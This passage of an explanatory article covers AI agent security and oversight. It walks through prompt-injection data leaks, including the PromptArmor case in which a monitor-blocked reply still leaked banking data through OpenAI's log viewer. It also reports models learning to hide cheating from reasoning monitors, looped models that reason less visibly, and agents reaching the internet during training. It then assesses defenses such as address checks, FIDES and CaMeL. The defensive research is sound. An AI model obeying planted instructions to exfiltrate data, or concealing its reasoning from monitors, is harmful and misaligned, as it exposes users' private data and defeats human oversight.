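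News reports have suggested that Astra uses a looped design, in which text passes through the same layers of the model several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI has not confirmed this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the design in small open models and found that monitors limited to actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that could read the written reasoning. In several hand-picked examples, extra loops made the final answer shorter, and it no longer mentioned the hint that had influenced it, although the written reasoning still did.

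Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for this type of monitoring. The reasoning has to exist and be necessary for hard tasks, humans have to be able to read it, and it has to reflect what the model actually computed. The monitor has to catch harmful behavior, and catch more of it than monitoring actions alone would. Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company reports a measure for all five conditions, although each condition has a measure reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

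### When reviewing a blocked reply leaks the data

The software that displays a monitor's findings is another renderer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates the danger of this with a mock banking tool that checks customers' identities. The tool used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's developer platform logged each conversation.

1. The tool gathered six sources of information about a customer. One contained text copied from the internet, with planted instructions in it.
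2. A user picked one of the tool's suggested questions. The model followed the planted instructions and wrote an image link whose address contained the customer's data.
3. A second model, acting as a monitor, flagged the reply. The tool blocked it, so the user's browser never requested the image.
4. A developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate.
5. The log viewer displayed the reply as formatted Markdown, and the developer's browser requested the image. The attacker's server received details of the customer's identity documents and finances.

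The monitor correctly flagged the reply, and that flag led the developer to open the log. A team with a more sensitive monitor would open more such logs. Other defenses in the banking tool, such as a content security policy, an image filter or a plain-text display, would also have protected only the tool's own screen, because OpenAI controlled how the log viewer displayed the reply.

Users can start the same sequence by accident. After a filter removes an image, the reply may look empty or broken, and the user may click thumbs-down, which can send the conversation to a developer for review. PromptArmor found similar weaknesses in OpenAI's preview screens for testing assistants and in an OpenAI starter app for developers.

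PromptArmor submitted its report on November 17, 2025, through BugCrowd, a company that screens security reports for OpenAI. Three days later, it sent steps for reproducing the leak, and it answered questions on November 24, 25 and 26. On December 4, the report was closed as "not applicable", and PromptArmor made the flaw public. OpenAI then said it had never seen the report because BugCrowd had handled it. It confirmed the flaw was real, and on January 22, 2026, it reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way.

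PromptArmor is fairly forgiving about the rejection and notes that leaks caused by planted text are hard to fit into the usual categories of security flaw. This one must have been especially hard to classify, because the planted text came from a website, the banking tool worked as intended, and the leak happened on a screen meant for investigating problems.

### Scoring an agent at several points

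Developers can look for such gaps before release by testing an agent's intermediate stages as well as its final output. Ghosh and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant this way. The assistant searches the web and a user's documents, summarizes what it finds, revises the summary after further searches and formats the result as a report.

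Suppose a tester plants a document that tells the assistant to add a phishing link, and the final report does not contain the link. The search may never have returned the document, the summarizer may have ignored the instruction, or a later step may have removed the link. If the search missed the document, the test does not show how the assistant would handle it, and a later search might return it.

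Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem with two kinds of probe. An *injection probe* inserts hostile text at a chosen point, such as directly into the search results. An *evaluation probe* scores how far the attack has succeeded at a later point, from 0 to 1. They placed evaluation probes at the first summary, the revision and the final report. They ran 21 attacks on each of 22 scenarios, repeating each attack five times, which gave 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

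Three scores per run can distinguish cases that look the same in the final report. A run that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 ends with a fairly clean report only because the last step removed the problem. A developer who later replaced that step, perhaps to save money, would expose the weakness in the earlier steps. A run that scores 0.1 throughout has no such weakness, at least for that attack.

The assistant was relatively easy to test because it follows a fixed sequence and doesn't choose its own tools. The test inserted text into the search results without checking whether an attacker could put it there, so the scores don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. All three evaluation points scored text, so an agent that sends email would need another probe on the tool call. The framework does call for checks on tool calls and their details.

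### Reading reasoning without rewarding it

A developer can use a monitor's verdict to alert someone or feed it back into training as a penalty. Some researchers want developers to read a model's reasoning but never to reward or penalize it.

One argument is that if a monitor lowers the score each time the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it may be easier. OpenAI tested this in March 2025 by giving agents a lower reward when their reasoning triggered the monitor. It concluded that stopping "bad thoughts" may not stop bad behavior. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties pressure models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do.

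*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but possibly fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Developers can't leave the reply unrewarded in the same way, because people use it. The reply may so be a poor place to look for admissions of misbehavior. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". Monitoring worked better when it included the reasoning behind the models' answers than when it covered the answers alone.

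Keeping reasoning out of training is difficult. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the chain of thought. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to rebuild the software responsible. OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had.

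Training can also change the reasoning indirectly, because it reinforces whatever reasoning leads to rewarded actions. OpenAI saw no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large training runs it examined in 2025. The later decline in Astra's monitorability, whatever its cause, shows that developers can't rely on that result for new models.

Monitoring a model's actions is difficult to separate from training on them, because a monitor that ends a task during training can also teach the model what the monitor detects. Anthropic modified the training version of its escape classifier to avoid encouraging models to evade it. OpenAI deliberately trains on actions, using graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is broken. This seems right, because a model has to learn somehow that breaking into other systems is unacceptable. But training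 on actions gives developers another reason not to train on the model's reasoning, so that they keep a check that training hasn't directly shaped.

### The costs of wider monitoring

Wider monitoring produces more false alarms. When Anthropic broadened its search for break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, which works out to more than a million transcripts reviewed for each relevant run. That ratio is tolerable when a machine does a one-time search, but it would make a system for alerting people useless.

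A monitor can also catch an attack because it flags so much. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have stopped the first three incidents almost immediately, since the instructions described an attack. When shown only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in security tests because they flag too much. Their results here are therefore poor evidence that a usable monitor would have done as well.

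False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems with training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use. Ghosh and colleagues reduced false positives by having several models judge an output before flagging it, but each extra judge costs money.

OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on reasoning monitors but gives no figure. It also describes a "monitorability tax". A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model is easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but it uses more computing power and may take longer to answer.

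Privacy is harder to weigh because most of the monitoring OpenAI and Anthropic describe in these accounts covers their own research and staff. Extending it to customers would mean reading whatever their agents read, including mail, medical records and company files. PromptArmor's banking example shows that a stored conversation can itself expose a customer. Outside checks add more readers. Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have access to raw reasoning, but acknowledge that developers may worry about rivals training on it and about dangerous information that appears only there.

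A monitor intrudes less on privacy when it reads only what it needs. To check the emailed sales report, it needs the recipient, the message and the attachment, but not the rest of the mailbox. A company can also have software read every session and let staff see only the flagged ones. The false alarm rate then determines how much privacy customers lose. With a million harmless sessions and a 1% false alarm rate, staff would read 10,000 private conversations.

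## Limiting what an output can do

Outputs that can do less harm need less careful review. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will fool the worker with lies, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund. Developers can likewise limit what a model's output can do, on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool the model.

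### Plain text only

The bluntest restriction is to display replies as plain text. An image address in the sales report would then appear as text, and the browser would not fetch the image. But the user would lose the logo, the chart and any clickable sources. Plain text restricts only the display, so a tool call could still email the report to the wrong person. If the agent replied through a messaging app with link previews, the app could still request the address.

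OpenAI's Lockdown Mode partly limits what ChatGPT's outputs can do. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and personal accounts began to receive it in June. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them.

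OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, adds that ChatGPT may not display images in regular replies, although users can still generate them. It also lists what the setting does not change or prevent: planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and Codex keeps its network access. In company workspaces, connected apps stay on unless an administrator restricts them, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users, but that is harder to accept for someone who has connected a work mailbox.

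### Cleaning and image proxies

Cleaning removes the dangerous elements from a reply and keeps the rest. Gemini, for example, blocks outside images but still shows headings and tables. For links, Google relies on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. If Safe Browsing has not yet recorded an attacker's new site, clicking a link to it could still leak data.

The security company Checkmarx reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing automatic image loading in Copilot Chat, because it did not consider this a vulnerability. Yet Microsoft had fixed the same kind of leak in Bing Chat and says it looks for variants of every reported flaw. It may have judged its various Copilot products differently.

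Every program that displays the output has to clean it. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could contain outside images, and opening it sent data to whoever ran the image server, even though only the user received the message.

An *image proxy* lets pictures appear without any contact between the user's computer and the stranger's server. The company's own server fetches each image and passes it to the user's browser. But a proxy that fetches any address it receives can leak data, just as Teams and Bing did in the attacks on Copilot, so it protects the data only if other software limits which addresses it may fetch.

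### OpenAI's address check

OpenAI's check, which it described in January 2026, makes that decision by comparing addresses with a record of the public web:

1. A crawler scans public web pages, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load a page or an image automatically, software compares the complete address with the crawler's records.
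3. If the address matches one of them exactly, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't match, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

Suppose the company logo is on a public website and the crawler has recorded its address, so ChatGPT can load it. If planted text then makes the model add the quarter's revenue to the end of that address, the new address won't match the recorded one, although it leads to the same website. The software only checks whether the address is new, so it doesn't have to recognize the revenue as private. The crawler records addresses without seeing the conversation, so those addresses are unlikely to contain anything from it.

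A list of trusted sites would have allowed both addresses. OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, a weakness like the one that EchoLeak exploited in Teams. Willison's posts describe four products whose lists failed for other reasons:

- Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's form could store whatever data the image request contained.
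- Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received the data.
- Antigravity, Google's coding program, allowed a site that lets anyone record incoming requests.
- Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could have an account and collect the victim's files.

An exact-address check would probably have stopped the first three, because the stolen data was part of a new address. It would not have stopped the fourth by itself, because the agent uploaded the files to a fixed address that contained no private data. OpenAI's guarantee is similarly limited to user data that an agent would quietly leak through the address itself. OpenAI says the guarantee does not make a page trustworthy or keep misleading instructions out of it.

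The check will also raise some false alarms, because the crawler's records may not include a page published this morning or a personal link to a shared document. OpenAI criticizes strict site lists because people learn to click through frequent warnings, but it doesn't say how often its own warning appears.

The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023 and got little response. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he reviews the technical paper that accompanied OpenAI's announcement and calls the check "a significant improvement". By his account, OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023 but left it out of its macOS and iOS apps, then strengthened it around August 2025. Small amounts of information can still leak.

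Finally, Rehberger worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check and may build features without it, a problem he has often seen in his security work. The missing protection in the macOS and iOS apps supports his concern, as does the log viewer that still loaded images from blocked replies in November 2025.

### Safe Url and Anthropic's fetching rule

OpenAI calls its broader mechanism *Safe Url*. In most of the attacks OpenAI knows of, the model refuses to send the data because of its safety training. For the remaining cases, Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to continue.

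The mechanism also covers pages and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Including searches makes sense because queries can also contain private data. Showing people the data that would be sent informs their decision better than a general warning does, although they can still approve it carelessly.

Anthropic uses a different test for its web-fetching tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch an address only if the address has already appeared in the conversation, for instance in a user's message or a search result, so it can't fetch one it composed itself. This rule requires no record of the public web, and it allows a new or private page if the user supplies the link. Developers can also limit the number of fetches or restrict them to chosen domains.

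Its weakness is that outsiders can also put addresses into a conversation. Willison noted in 2025 that many applications insert outside text into the user's message, and the tool then accepts any address in that text. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a related gap that appeared in July 2026. The researcher Ayush Paul used links inside a fetched page to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages, which closed the gap but made it harder for Claude to explore a website.

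### Isolating generated apps

ChatGPT can also write small programs in Canvas, its workspace for documents and code, and in ChatGPT Apps. A program can contact a server at any time while it runs, so checking the addresses in the reply is not enough. OpenAI runs these programs in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

A sales dashboard in this sandbox could recalculate totals and redraw its charts freely, but the user would have to agree before it could send the figures to an outside server. In Lockdown Mode, users can't give Canvas programs that permission, so blocking the transfer doesn't depend on how carefully someone reads the request.

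Isolation can fail, as it did in Copilot's Python environment. It also doesn't make outputs more accurate, because a dashboard with a wrong formula runs just as well in a sandbox.

### Tracking which data influenced an action

A sandbox does not help with a tool call that is supposed to reach the outside world. The agent has to be able to email the sales report, but only to the right person. The email is probably fine if the user named the recipient, but it may be an attack if the address came from a line in one of the sales files, even though the tool call could look identical in both cases.

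*Data-flow tracking* separates these cases by recording where each piece of information came from and what it has influenced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents, counts FIDES and CaMeL among several recent systems that take this approach. It concludes that unsafe behavior can come from "influence, not content alone".

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for how confidential the data is. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. Each tool has a rule about which labels it accepts, and the software checks the rule before the tool runs.

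In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts public bug reports. One report contains planted instructions to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to decide. This works even if the model follows the planted instructions.

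FIDES also depends on developers labeling their data correctly. It treats the output of an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Strict labels, on the other hand, can block useful actions. After the agent reads one untrusted bug report, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes the report from it, and may then block actions unrelated to the report.

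### The cost in completed tasks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) measured how the rules affect task completion, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Enforcing the rules reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 against an unprotected agent to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

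| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules enforced | FIDES with rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack | 93 | 20 | 48 |

FIDES generally did better than the rules alone because it hides untrusted text from the main model. The main model can pass the text along as a named item without reading it, and a second model with no tools summarizes it when necessary. In the travel tasks, the rules rarely blocked anything, so the extra steps only made the work harder. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. Some of the failures were intentional, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

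CaMeL separates the two roles more strictly, building on an earlier proposal by Willison. The main model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before any files are opened. For the sales report, the program might read the regional files, have the second model summarize them and email the result to a named colleague. A line planted in a file could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add an email to someone else.

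In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October with five models, using teams of agents in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialized ones. On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or about 24 tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points, or about 15 tasks.

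On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL therefore reduced the number of completed tasks without improving security on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against judging CaMeL by that result alone, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested. The argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing a new attack.

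The remaining 0.2%, about nine attacks in 4,745 runs, all succeeded when one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained planted text, and the coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its instructions to a notification agent. Although CaMeL was protecting each agent, the notification agent treated the whole message, including the untrusted data, as its user's request and sent the data to Julie and an outsider.

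Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately. Their software rejects any instruction that includes material from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version. The change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

These figures cover only part of what CaMeL can do. The researchers used no rules about which data may go to whom, so they tested whether planted text could add or change steps, but not whether it could corrupt the contents of an email the user had requested. Adding such rules would probably also block some legitimate tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, adds that tracking can substantially slow agents, and that developers still lack good principles for deciding when to relax a label.

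### A chart tool that cannot carry a link

FIDES can also restrict the form of an answer. If an agent has to check whether an email contains a meeting request, the second model can read the email and return only yes or no. Text planted in the email might make that answer wrong, but the answer can't carry new instructions to the agent.

A developer could design a chart tool on the same principle. Suppose the tool accepts three inputs and rejects everything else:

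- a chart type, which must be "bar" or "line"
- up to 12 labels, each with no more than 30 letters, digits and spaces
- one number for each label

The model fills in these values, and a fixed program draws the chart as a picture. For the sales report, the model would submit "bar", the labels "Q2" and "Q3", and the numbers 50 and 52, in millions of dollars.

The charting tool has no input for a web address, an outside image, a font or code. Planted text therefore can't make the chart contact a server or turn it into a fake login button, as happened with Copilot's diagrams. Labels are part of the picture, so they can't become links. The model could still put a customer's name in a label, but the name would stay on the user's screen unless someone sent the chart elsewhere. The chat program must also block other ways of drawing charts, or planted text could get the model to use one of them.

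The chart can still mislead. None of the three inputs controls the scale, so the drawing program chooses it. If the program starts the axis at 49, sales appear to triple. The developer can prevent this by starting every bar chart at zero. But the model could subtract 49 from both figures and submit 1 and 3, labeled "Q2 above 49M" and "Q3 above 49M". The axis would start at zero and the labels would be true, but the second bar would still be three times as tall as the first.

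A stricter version would have the model choose rows from the company's sales file instead of typing numbers. The drawing program would then copy the values from those rows, which rules out invented or altered figures. The model would still choose the rows, so it could start the chart in an unusually bad quarter.

Users would lose scatter plots, maps and clickable charts, and the limit on allowed characters would reject ordinary labels like "R&D". The developer could safely restore some features, such as error bars, which need only more numbers. A company logo would need an image address, so the developer would have to decide which addresses to allow.
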